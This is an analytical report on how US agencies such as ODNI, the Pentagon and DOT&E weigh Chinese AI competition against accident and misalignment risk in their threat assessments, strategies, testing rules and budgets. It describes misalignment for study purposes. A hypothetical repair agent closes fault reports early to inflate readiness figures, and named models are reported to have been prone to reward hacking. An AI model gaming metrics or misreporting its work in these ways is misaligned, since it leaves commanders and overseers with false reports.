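# How national security agencies rank rival-state AI against accident and misalignment risk

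## The dangers being ranked and the agencies that rank them

National security agencies monitor what other governments do with artificial intelligence, and they also build and use their own. A rival's systems may turn out better than theirs, and their own systems may fail or do something nobody asked for. An agency that takes both dangers seriously still has to put one first, because its money, skilled staff and time are limited.

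Suppose the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense (which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War), is developing a system that picks out vehicles in drone video. It can spend an extra dollar on features that keep the system ahead of its Chinese counterpart or on another trial in fog. It can assign an extra analyst to study Chinese military AI or the system's own mistakes. It can also lengthen the trial by a month or give troops the system a month sooner. The Pentagon doesn't publish a table of such choices, but it publishes more strategies, rules, budgets and test reports than other large militaries do, and an outsider can work out a good part of the ranking from them.

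### Rival-state AI, accidents and misalignment

*Rival-state AI* is AI that another government, above all China's, builds or uses for military, intelligence or economic advantage. In March 2025, for example, US intelligence agencies judged that the Chinese army probably planned to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to create fake news, imitate personas and enable attack networks, according to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*.

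*Accident risk* is the chance that a state's own AI system does harm through error, brittleness, misuse by its operators or unexpected interaction with other systems. An armed drone that mistakes a farmer's lorry for a missile launcher and fires is one example. The Pentagon calls this an "unintended engagement", which a 2012 directive quoted by the Federation of American Scientists defines as force that damages people or objects "that human operators did not intend to be the targets". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that directive and kept the aim of making such failures rarer and less harmful.

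*Misalignment risk* is the chance that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, including when it is working competently. For example, an AI agent that schedules repairs for a fighter squadron might be trained to raise the number of aircraft listed as ready, and it might close fault reports early because that raises the number fastest. The software would have no bug in the usual sense, and it could pass a plain performance test because it scores well on the measure its developers chose, but the commander would have fewer working aircraft than the screen shows.

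Official language can fail to distinguish accidents from misalignment. The U.S. Intelligence Community's yearly threat assessment (2026) called for careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before military and intelligence uses of AI spread widely. That phrase would cover both the drone and the repair agent.

The danger from a rival and the danger from one's own systems also overlap. Human Rights Watch (2023) reproduced the Pentagon's list of reasons why an autonomous weapon might fail. It begins with human error, malfunctions and coding errors, but about half the entries are enemy actions such as cyber attack, jamming, spoofing and decoys. Although the list is open-ended, it has no entry for a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. A rival can exploit a brittle system, so testing against decoys both reduces accident risk and helps prepare for a conflict with China.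 Fear of a rival can also make accidents more likely, because a commander worried about falling behind may cut a trial short, and the untested system may then hit the wrong target.

### What checking a system involves

*Test and evaluation* (T&E) means measuring what a system does, in the laboratory or in realistic use, and judging whether that is good enough. US law separates developmental testing, which engineers do while they can still change the design, from operational testing, which is done in the field under realistic combat conditions to find out whether ordinary troops could fight with the system.

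*TEVV* adds verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its purpose. An image classifier might pass verification by finding 95% of the tanks in an agreed set of pictures, as its contract requires, but fail validation because it is useless in Norway, since the set had no snow in it.

*Assurance* is evidence that justifies confidence in a system. GovernmentCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support* reported that Jane Pinelis, then head of AI assurance at the Pentagon's AI office, described the goal as providing arguments and evidence that AI systems can meet the requirements of the troops who use them. Some US documents also use the word for a guarantee that a supplier cannot switch a system off, so a budget line for "assurance" could refer to either.

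*Failure analysis* means recording what went wrong in a test or in use, finding the cause, and changing the system or the rules. It is probably the easiest of these activities to skip, because a cancelled trial is visible in the schedule, but nobody notices that a failure went unexamined until it happens again.

### Who decides what in the United States

The White House sets broad aims through the National Security Strategy and executive orders, and sends the yearly budget request to Congress. Its AI Action Plan directed the Pentagon to drive AI adoption. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg cited that instruction as a reason for reorganising the Pentagon's AI office in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

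Congress approves the agencies' funding, writes the testing laws and can reorganise the Pentagon. Its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines how agencies spend and perform, often at a congressional committee's request. GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them.

The intelligence community, the agencies led by the Director of National Intelligence, describes threats to policymakers. It does not choose the army's weapons or set the rules for testing them.

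The Secretary issues the Pentagon's strategies and directives and settles budget disputes. Much of the AI work falls to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Its charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), requires the head of the office to speed up the adoption of AI "to generate competitive advantage", and also to lead AI assurance policy and develop better ways to test AI. The trade-off between fast adoption and assurance is therefore handled within one office, and outsiders see only the resulting decisions.

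CDAO also leads Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme to make AI systems safe, lawful and trustworthy. The programme has a competitive purpose too. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review from October 2026, reports that the Pentagon expects trustworthy systems to overcome users' hesitancy and so speed up adoption. A mention of Responsible AI in a strategy is therefore weak evidence that its writers put accident risk first.

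The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has a narrower job and a firmer legal basis. Congress created the office in 1983 to oversee realistic weapons tests. Under the statute in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the director is a Senate-confirmed civilian who may give views directly to the Secretary without anyone's approval. The director's strongest powers come from section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10*. Operational testing of a major weapons programme cannot begin until the director has approved the test plan and its projected funding in writing. The Pentagon cannot move from small early batches to full production until Congress has received the director's report.

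Those powers have limits that matter for AI. DOT&E can only advise on developmental testing, where engineers would find many software faults. Its approval power applies to major programmes, including any that the director designates as major. According to GAO, the Pentagon counted 378 AI use cases in February 2026, and probably few are weapons programmes of that size. DOT&E also does not control the funding for the required tests, which comes from the budget of the system under test. A programme manager who is already late and over budget therefore has to pay for tests that might delay the programme further.

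The armed services buy most of the weapons and run most of the trials. They have their own test teams, while the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, sets policy and oversees the larger programmes (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025).

### From threat assessment to test plan

A danger that officials name in a threat assessment must pass through many stages before it changes what anyone tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes the middle stages. Policy officials turn the national strategies into planning guidance. Each service or agency then drafts a five-year spending plan, which a central office of analysts reviews. The Pentagon's comptroller turns the first year of the plans into a budget request. Congress usually receives the request in February and votes an appropriation, the law that supplies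 the money. The Pentagon also issues directives that assign duties to named officials. In the last stage, a programme office writes a test plan.

Two judgements in the March 2026 threat assessment differ in how easily they can lead to action. The U.S. Intelligence Community called China the "most capable competitor" in AI, and also wrote that humans must keep control of the machines. The judgement about China easily justifies a purchase, since a faster rival is a reason to speed up one's own programme. The judgement about control has to become a duty, then a requirement in a particular programme, then a line in a test plan, and it can be dropped at any of these steps.

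In December 2021, the Pentagon decided to set up the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), but it did not issue the office's charter until November 2024. Before then, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that delays in issuing key documents had left other parts of the department unclear about what CDAO was responsible for.

The next weak point is putting directives into practice in individual programmes. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI contains 64 lines of effort, and the services and agencies must find their own people and resources for their share. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), GAO asked ten of these organisations about one AI project each. Four answered that no requirement for the project matched the principles of Responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor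 the system's outputs. Ten projects out of hundreds are too few to give a rate for the whole department, but they show that a principle can be official policy for years without reaching a project's requirements.

Timing also causes losses. The budget cycle typically begins more than two years before the money is due to be spent, so when a new strategy comes out, officials have already planned budgets under older guidance, although the Secretary can order changes along the way. If Congress then misses its deadline and passes a stopgap funding law, the Pentagon is barred from starting new projects. In its *DOD PPBE Reform Implementation Plan*, the Department of Defense complained that this keeps it from matching China's pace. The ban can delay new testing efforts as well as new weapons.

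Even when Congress funds oversight, it may not get the oversight it wanted. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more fast-track purchasing programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In February 2026, its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. The office had lost much of its civilian staff by then. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raised the question of whether Congress needs to explicitly require oversight of fast-track programmes.

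### Declared and revealed priority

An agency's *declared* priority is what its leaders say comes first, and its *revealed* priority is what its rules, spending and staffing show comes first. The two differed in the fast-track programmes, most of which went without the wider oversight that Congress had funded.

Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that the office in charge of overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The vacancies may reflect the low priority the Pentagon gives this work, but a hiring freeze or better pay in industry could also explain them. Comparing the office's vacancy rate with that of teams that build AI would make the figure more informative.

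The August 2025 reorganisation is harder still to interpret. Feinberg moved CDAO, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. According to the Congressional Research Service, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led CDAO's predecessor, took the move as a message to the forces that AI "isn't a priority", while supporters called it the next step in an "AI-first push". CDAO's adoption and assurance work moved together, so neither interpretation shows which of the two the Pentagon values more or how it ranks the dangers.

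### Crowding out as a claim that evidence can refute

Critics of the AI race with China often argue that it displaces safety work. A testable version of this claim is that when an agency gives more weight to rival-state AI, its testing, assurance and failure analysis get less money, fewer staff or weaker authority than they otherwise would.

The last clause of the claim is the hardest to establish. A fall in test staff after a strategy about China would fit the claim, but a general drive to shrink the civil service might also have caused it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth justified the 2025 cuts at DOT&E by citing redundant functions as well as speed of deployment. To support the claim, evidence would have to show that the cuts came after the rivalry sharpened, that they had a stated or traceable link to it, and that testers lost more than comparable offices did. Steady or rising resources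 for testing during a period of sharper rivalry would count against the claim. This is quite possible, since a military facing an enemy who jams and spoofs has good reason to test harder.

An in-between case arises if spending on new AI systems doubles while the testing budget stays the same. The testers lose no funding, but each system gets about half the scrutiny. This reduces safety, but it is crowding out only if the testers would have received more funding without the race.

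Six kinds of public evidence bear on how agencies rank these dangers. Waivers, which are official permissions to skip a required check, can be especially informative because some leave a written record. For example, the U.S. Code requires a Secretary who waives live-fire testing of a weapon to certify to Congress that the test would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
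|---|---|---|
| Named threats | Which danger leaders put first in words | A report on foreign threats will mostly name foreigners |
| Binding duties | Which checks an official must carry out | A duty may apply only to large weapons programmes |
| Waivers | How readily officials give up a check | Nobody needs a waiver from a rule that does not apply |
| Money | How much an agency will pay for each purpose | Much test spending sits inside the budgets of individual weapons |
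| Staff | Whether anyone is there to do the work | Slow hiring can look like a low priority |
| Failure records | Whether an agency learns from what went wrong | A short record can mean few failures or little looking |

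## How to read intelligence threat assessments

Named threats are the easiest of these six kinds of evidence to find, because US intelligence agencies publish a list of them every year in the Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified report that was 34 pages long in 2026. A 2020 law requires a yearly report on worldwide threats to US national security. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, writes the assessment with the other agencies, and the Director presents it to Congress.

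### A procedure for reading one edition

A reader can search a threat assessment for "AI", "autonomous" and "uncrewed", copy out each passage, and note the source of the danger, where the passage appears in the document and how confident the agencies are.

The danger may come from a state, a group such as a ransomware gang, or the technology itself. If the agencies name nobody, the reader should write "nobody named", because readers can easily assume China out of habit. Tulsi Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, told senators that "cyber actors" had used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort data from governments, health services and religious institutions. The written version from her office, ODNI (2026), named no country either. But Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) calls the operation "China-run". A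 reader relying on the article would record China as the source, which neither version of the statement supports.

The order of topics in a threat assessment is weaker evidence of the agencies' priorities than it looks. In the 2023 and 2024 editions, the agencies warned that the order did not necessarily show the topics' importance. They dropped that warning in 2025, and in 2026 Gabbard told senators that the order followed the "structure of priorities" in the President's National Security Strategy. The order of chapters in 2026 therefore reflects a ranking set by the White House. The order of sentences is less informative. The written statement mentions the need for human control of AI before the judgement that China is the most capable competitor, but Gabbard put China first when she spoke.

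The agencies' writing standards define some terms for likelihood as percentage ranges. "Probably" and "likely" mean a 55 to 80 percent chance, and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 percent. "Could" and "may" have no assigned percentage. Many sentences are unqualified statements, and some express a need ("it is essential") with no estimate of what happens if it isn't met.

### The March 2026 assessment, passage by passage

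In the 2026 edition, AI has its own section in a chapter called "Technological Challenges", which comes right after the chapter on the American homeland. The "top concerns" for the homeland include drug trafficking, migration, terrorism and major power competition, but not AI.

| Passage | Who the danger comes from | Where it stands | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a significant impact on national security | Nobody named | Foreword | "Expected" |
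| AI opens up new risks that need analysis from the outset | The technology | Opening of the technology chapter | Flat statement |
| Humans must keep control of the machines | The technology and its users | First paragraph on AI | A need, with no likelihood |
| Other powers' progress challenges US advantages | Rival states | Second paragraph on AI | Flat statement |
| Military and intelligence uses need careful engineering | The technology | Bullet point under the paragraph on other powers | A need, with no likelihood |
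| China is the most capable competitor and aims to lead by 2030 | China | Last paragraph on AI | Flat statement |
| Drones, especially with AI, will bring real-time targeting within reach of many militaries | Any military | Section on military threats | Firm forecast |
| China will try to depend less on the United States for AI | China | Overview of China | "Likely" |

The passages on rivals are much more detailed than those on the technology, although a count of rows would suggest a fairly even balance. The U.S. Intelligence Community described China's aim, its target date and its means: a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and foreign partnerships. The agencies described no system, past failure or likelihood for the danger from the technology itself. This difference in detail is better evidence of where their attention lies than the order of the paragraphs, although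 it may partly reflect how much they know about each subject.

### Human control and autonomous weapons

The agencies wrote that AI had already influenced targeting in recent conflicts and could make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. In a separate passage, they wrote that the spread of remotely operated and autonomous weapons in Ukraine had sped up tactical adaptation, with both sides devising new measures and countermeasures within weeks. That passage is about how fast an enemy can adapt, and the agencies did not discuss what happens when such a weapon picks the wrong target.

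The call for careful engineering before AI spreads through military and intelligence work is the closest these assessments come to a warning about accidents at home. It names no country, so it presumably covers American systems too, and a test director could cite it to a programme manager who is rushing.

In her testimony, Gabbard gave a warning that has no equivalent in the assessment. She said that humans must stay in control of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This is nearer to misalignment than to accident, since it describes machines acting against people's interests on their own. She did not say whose machines she meant or how likely the danger was. She also told senators that adopting AI at scale "poses serious risks", and did not say that those risks depend on who leads the AI race.

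### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The U.S. Intelligence Community's February 2023 threat assessment covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, then climate and health, before turning to technology on page 26. That section warns that AI and biotechnology are spreading faster than companies and governments can "prevent dangerous outcomes". The warning attributes the danger to the pace of development, and its wording is broad enough to cover accidents as well as misuse.

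A year later, the U.S. Intelligence Community kept much of the sentence but removed the mention of dangerous outcomes. It now described companies and governments as struggling to shape norms on "civil liberties, privacy, and ethics". The agencies added a warning about AI's "unintended consequences", but their examples were deepfakes, misinformation, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons, most of which somebody would have to make on purpose. The passage therefore belongs mainly under misuse, although a keyword search would file it under accident risk because of that phrase. The same edition covered the Chinese army's research into AI for missile guidance, target detection and autonomous systems.

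The U.S. Intelligence Community's March 2025 Annual Threat Assessment arranges its material "by actor or perpetrator" and has no technology chapter. Its main passages on AI are in the sections on China and Russia. They describe how pro-China accounts used AI-generated news anchors to stir up American arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion, and how Russia used AI-enabled anti-drone equipment in Ukraine. The agencies judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030.

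This layout left little room for dangers that nobody causes deliberately. Even the origin of COVID-19, which might have been a laboratory accident, moved from the health section to the chapter on China. The general warning about AI was missing in 2025 and returned with the technology chapter in 2026. The change of layout could explain both the warning's absence and its return, even if the agencies thought the risk was equally serious throughout.

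### How critics and defenders read the 2026 edition

Mark Montgomery and Johanna Yang work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026), they praised the technology chapter for treating AI and quantum computing as "force multipliers for adversary operations". They thought the assessment was sharper than the intelligence analysis in that year's national security and defence strategies, but that it still underestimated America's adversaries, particularly in current cyber operations and over Taiwan. Their description of the chapter fits its sentences about China well, but fits its list of military uses less well because the agencies mostly did not say whose AI they were describing.

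In *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, Kozlowskyj (2026) saw a "structural shift" towards treating technology as a geopolitical competition. This is partly right, since technology moved from the back of the report to the second chapter. But the 2023 and 2024 editions also had technology sections, and the 2025 edition focused more on rivals than any of the others, so the shift did not begin in 2026.

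Defense One raised a different objection, that the agencies had given AI far more prominence but left out its use in disinformation and election interference. At the 2024 hearing, Avril Haines, then the Director, had told Congress that Russia was using AI tools in its influence efforts in Ukraine. Defense One noted that the Trump administration had since dismantled much of the government's work against misinformation. If that policy explains the omission, the agencies can drop a foreign threat from the list for reasons that have little to do with its size.

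When a threat assessment omits a risk, readers can't tell from the omission whether the agencies considered the risk and rejected it or never considered it. A short list is still defensible, because a threat assessment is supposed to be selective. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) highlights a passage in the foreword where the agencies caution against thinking that every problem is "of equal importance to the U.S." and ask for prudent priorities.

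### Why silence about American accidents proves little

The assessment covers mostly foreign threats by design, so its omission of accidents with American AI does not show that analysts weighed them and ranked them low. An agency ranks the dangers it is responsible for. A list from agencies that gather foreign intelligence would be full of rivals even if everyone in government privately thought accidents were worse.

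The introduction to the 2026 edition sets two more limits on which threats are covered. The edition concentrates on threats "primarily during the next year", which tends to exclude misalignment in systems that nobody has built yet. It also says that all the threats it includes require "a robust intelligence response". More spying would do little about a fault in a Pentagon targeting program, which needs testing and repair.

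The agencies' remit only partly explains their focus on rival states, because their assessments also include dangers that have no enemy behind them. In 2023 they covered climate change and the risk that poor training would let pathogens escape during research. In 2026 they again mentioned the accidental release of pathogens. The assessments can therefore cover accidents, at least when the accident might happen abroad or spread across borders.

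Intelligence agencies could also cover foreign AI accidents. For example, a Chinese naval drone could mistake a Japanese patrol boat for an attacker near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. The 2026 threat assessment warns that more Chinese military and coast guard activity there could lead to accidents and unintended escalation, but it doesn't mention AI. This omission is more informative than the absence of American AI accidents, because foreign, near-term risks are a normal target for intelligence. It suggests that the agencies worry more about Chinese AI working well than about it malfunctioning.

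A reader who wants to see rival-state AI ranked against accident and misalignment risk needs a document from someone responsible for both. The National Security Strategy qualifies, since the President is responsible for watching China and for the Pentagon's own systems. Another candidate is the assessment of global catastrophic risks that Congress ordered from the Department of Homeland Security in 2022, under a law that covers both deliberate and accidental threats from emerging technologies. That assessment is limited to catastrophes, though, so a drone that destroys the wrong lorry would fall far below its threshold. The everyday failures that testers look for may not appear in any public national ranking.

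### How collection priorities keep the order in place

The threat assessment reflects what the agencies collected. Their main tool for setting collection priorities is the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a matrix that lists topics against countries and non-state groups. The President approves the topics, and the Director of National Intelligence manages the matrix. Officials can mark a technology as a high priority for China or Russia, but the matrix has no obvious place for a fault in the Pentagon's own software.

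When Chinese AI is a high intelligence priority, more collectors, linguists and analysts work on it. Their additional reports allow the next threat assessment to be more specific about China, which then helps to justify the high priority. Records of American AI failures mostly stay with programme offices, test teams and contractors, so intelligence analysts would have little to draw on even if they wanted to cover those failures. The cycle is plausible, but outsiders cannot confirm it because the priority matrix is secret and cannot be compared with changes in the published text.

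The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June directive on AI in national security, publicly directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise foreign AI. A comparable order on accidents and misalignment would require a named official to collect failures of US systems and report them to the same readers by a deadline. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), the memorandum's orders with deadlines cover how agencies procure, deploy, secure and staff AI. That summary doesn't mention failure analysis, although an order about securing AI could include some.

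If a President issued an order on rival-state AI but no matching order on accidents and misalignment, that would be much stronger evidence that those risks rank lower than their omission from a threat assessment. Intelligence agencies can explain the omission by saying that American accidents are another agency's responsibility. That explanation isn't available to a President who instructs both the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon in one memorandum.

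### A public warning about a rival

A government warning about rival AI can be very specific. In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that they also listed which American model each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. In a passage that CyberScoop quoted, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

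The same reading procedure works on this advisory. The agencies attributed the danger to six companies and connected it to the Chinese state by judging that the government was "likely" aware. They also took the scale of the campaigns as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy, CyberScoop reported. Being aware of a campaign is much less than directing it, but the remark about industrial policy comes closer to treating distillation as a state project. The harm the agencies described is the loss of a commercial and technical lead, and none of the conduct they described involves a weapon, so the advisory belongs under rival-state AI only in the sense of economic advantage.

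The warning also followed several earlier accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of distillation earlier in the year, before the White House made its own accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, argued at the time that the copied abilities might not hold up as detection improved. The agencies still thought the matter serious enough to publish a detailed notice five months later.

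American AI companies had good reason to press this case because they had been harmed and could see the suspicious requests in their own records. A contractor whose image classifier mistakes lorries for missile launchers also has records of the failure, but it could lose its next contract by publishing them. Officials who want equally detailed warnings about American failures would probably have to require contractors to report them. Of the three agencies behind the advisory, CISA would be the most natural publisher of such warnings, since its job is to protect domestic systems.

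## How to compare strategies and presidential directives

Presidents and defence secretaries are responsible for American systems as well as for keeping up with China, so their strategies and directives can show a ranking that a threat assessment can't. Counting mentions of rival countries is a poor way to find that ranking, though. The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy named China and Russia, while neither Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy nor President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security names a rival country. That change would suggest that the rivalry had faded, yet Hegseth's strategy uses the word "race" five times in six pages.

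Diplomatic habit may explain some of these omissions. Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) noted that Trump also left China out of an executive order on AI in February 2019, and that a day later the Pentagon published a strategy describing a "destabilizing" Chinese threat.

### Five facts about each duty

A more reliable method is to list the duties in a document and record five facts about each: who is responsible for it, when it is due, how to tell whether it succeeded, how it is funded, and what happens if nobody does it. Officials will find a duty harder to ignore when the document specifies all five than when it specifies none.

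The reader first copies out every order, usually marked by "shall", "must" or "I direct", and lists sentences with "should", "may" or "will seek to" separately as recommendations. The reader then marks each order as a speed duty if it gets AI into use sooner or more widely, and as a safety duty if it makes accidents or misalignment less likely or failures easier to find. Some orders fit neither label, such as an order to collect intelligence on foreign AI, which concerns a rival but doesn't put any American system into service.

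| Fact to record | What fills the cell | What leaves it blank |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named post or office | "Agencies" |
| Deadline | A date or a number of days | "Rapidly", "on an ongoing basis" |
| Measure | A result that could show failure | "Sufficient" or "rigorous" testing |
| Money | A sum or a named fund | A general clause that all work depends on Congress's funding |
| Penalty | Lost funding, a lost contract or a complaint to a superior | A reminder that officials are accountable |

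The sentence "Agencies shall rigorously test AI systems" fills none of the five cells. Suppose a Secretary instead ordered the head of testing to report by 1 March which AI systems had finished a field trial, and cut off funding in April for those that hadn't. That order would fill every cell except money.

This method tends to understate officials' attention to safety. They write a strategy mainly to change things, and older laws and directives on testing stay in force whether or not a new strategy repeats them. A blank safety cell may only mean that the Secretary was content with the existing rules. Some duties are also secret. The 2018 strategy was a public summary of a classified one, and both 2026 documents have classified annexes.

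### The older documents, 2018 to 2025

The Department of Defense's 2018 AI strategy is about equally vague on adopting AI quickly and on making it safe. The department warned that failure to adopt AI would leave it with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people". It also made military ethics and AI safety one of the five parts of its approach, and promised research into systems with a lower risk of accidents and "less unexpected behavior". It promised to consider the "emergent effects" of two or more systems interacting. But it set no deadline or budget for these promises, or for its promises to field AI quickly. It gave the main responsibility for both to a new office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

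In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created, urged the Pentagon to be ready for AI by 2025. It also called for a senior official for Responsible AI in each national security department. The commission couldn't give orders, so its proposals count as recommendations until Congress or an agency adopts them.

The Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI has 64 lines of effort, so it would do very well in a count of safety duties. It does less well when those duties are coded for owner and money. In the copy held by StratML, an online collection of government plans, "all DoD Components" must keep their AI in line with the department's ethical principles, so that duty has no single owner. The money cell is also blank, because the components had to find their own people and resources.

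President Biden's memorandum of October 2024, known as NSM-25, has the most specific safety duties in the series. His national security adviser presented it as a strategy for "harnessing the power and managing the risks of AI" (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). The memorandum (full text in AGORA, 2024, *National Security Memorandum on AI*) gave the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two advanced models before their release. The NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests of how far models could help hackers. The Energy Department had to complete a first nuclear evaluation of a model within 30 days of getting access to it. Each duty has a responsible agency, a deadline and a result that can be checked, but no named fund or penalty.

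Most of the tests with deadlines, however, dealt with what a hostile user might do with a commercial model. One came closer to misalignment by testing whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". Biden left agencies to evaluate the AI they wanted to use for national security work. They had 180 days to issue rules requiring "sufficient test and evaluation practices" for high-impact uses, but the memorandum does not define "sufficient". Even this memorandum, which emphasizes safety more than any other document in the series, set looser requirements on accidents with American military systems than on misuse.

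The timing weakened NSM-25 further. Biden signed it on October 24, 2024 and left office on January 20, 2025. Only two of its deadlines fell between those dates, and both were for setting up groups of officials. The next deadlines came two days after he left, under a president who wanted a different policy.

Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a 2026 White House fact sheet, lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. On safety, the plan recommends investment in "interpretability, control, and robustness", according to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on misalignment from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model.

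Within a month, the plan's instruction to adopt AI had helped to justify the reorganisation of the Pentagon's AI office. In March 2026, CNAS was still urging federal research agencies to look for ways to follow up the safety recommendation. That doesn't prove nobody had started, since research programmes take longer to set up than a new reporting line.

### The January 2026 strategy

In a January 9 memorandum, the Department of War (2026) strategy, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force and set up seven "pace-setting projects". One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to commercial models. The table codes the main duties, beginning with those on speed.

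| Duty | Owner | Deadline | Measure | Money or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the seven projects | One accountable leader for each | First demonstration within six months | Speed of deployment and length of operational cycles, reported monthly | A 2025 spending law, a budget reserve and existing AI funds |
| Field the newest commercial models | The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) | Within 30 days of public release | The same 30 days | A primary criterion in future purchases |
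| Open up data for AI | Services and agencies | Catalogues within 30 days | Reasons for any refusal within seven days | A refusal can go up to the Deputy Secretary |
| Bring AI into plans and exercises | Service chiefs and combatant commanders | AI lead in post within 30 days | Quarterly reports to Hegseth | Exercises without meaningful AI face a funding review |
| Write benchmarks for "model objectivity" | CDAO | 90 days | The benchmarks | A primary criterion in purchases |
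| Set criteria for "robust experimentation" | CDAO | None | None | None |

The last row comes closest to a general safety duty, but it lists only an owner. The objectivity benchmarks are a borderline case. Hegseth wanted models that give "objectively truthful responses", which sounds like a test of accuracy, but he put the order in a passage against diversity policies and "social ideology". Mark Dalton, who directs technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected in its *Tech leader* that the requirement mixes real technical needs with politics. He asked what objectivity would mean when a model judges an adversary's intentions or recommends targets. A benchmark for political slant also wouldn't measure whether a model can distinguish a lorry from a missile launcher.

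The monthly speed reports probably matter more than the rhetoric. If a project leader adds four weeks of trials in fog, that month's figures show the delay, but no speed figure improves if the trials find a fault that would have killed somebody. Hegseth also ordered measures of each AI system's usage and "mission impact", and wrote that these would be the main basis for later funding decisions. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* concluded that the Pentagon now measures success "not by reliability or performance" but by the rate of adoption. That goes slightly too far, because an unreliable system could score badly on mission impact. But Hegseth didn't define the term, and usage figures are much easier to collect.

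The 30-day rule leaves little time to find out how a new model behaves. Hegseth justified it by writing that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". CNAS describes less steady progress. Two models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, were clearly more capable than earlier ones but also notably prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training through a trick the developers did not intend. Later models from both companies were more capable and misbehaved less. A unit that always takes the latest model would have received o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 as promptly as the better-behaved models that followed.

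Hegseth dealt with testing under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers". He wanted to eliminate blockers to data sharing, permits to operate software, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring "and other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". He seems to have counted testing itself among the things that slow the department down, since he wrote "other policies that inhibit" and went on to create a board that can waive rules not set by statute. Taken literally, though, the opening words are about removing obstacles to testing, which would help testers who lack data or staff.

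It is unclear how much faster the Pentagon could adopt AI by testing it less. Scharre (2026), a military AI specialist at CNAS, agreed with the strategy's focus on speed and thought assurance would "need to catch up". But he blamed slow adoption on rigid bureaucracies, slow purchasing and a military culture that resists change, and called it a fallacy to blame policies or worries about ethics. If he is right, lighter testing would add risk without saving much time.

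This pressure has already reached the Department of the Air Force, whose *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites Hegseth's strategy as one of its authorities. In it, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told every leader to "dismantle barriers" and wrote that carrying out the strategy "is not optional".

### What "imperfect alignment" may mean

In a much-quoted sentence, Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system's goals match the goals people intended. Officials also use it to mean agreement between offices, or between a programme and a policy.

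CNAS read "alignment" in the AI sense, while noting that the strategy doesn't define the word. The best support for this reading is the Pentagon's own lexicon, in which the Chief Digital and AI Office defines alignment, for generative AI, as "a measure of whether artificial intelligence models represent human preferences or values" and includes a separate entry for the "alignment problem". Hegseth gave his next order in the same paragraph to that office, so the people who had to carry out the strategy knew the technical meaning.

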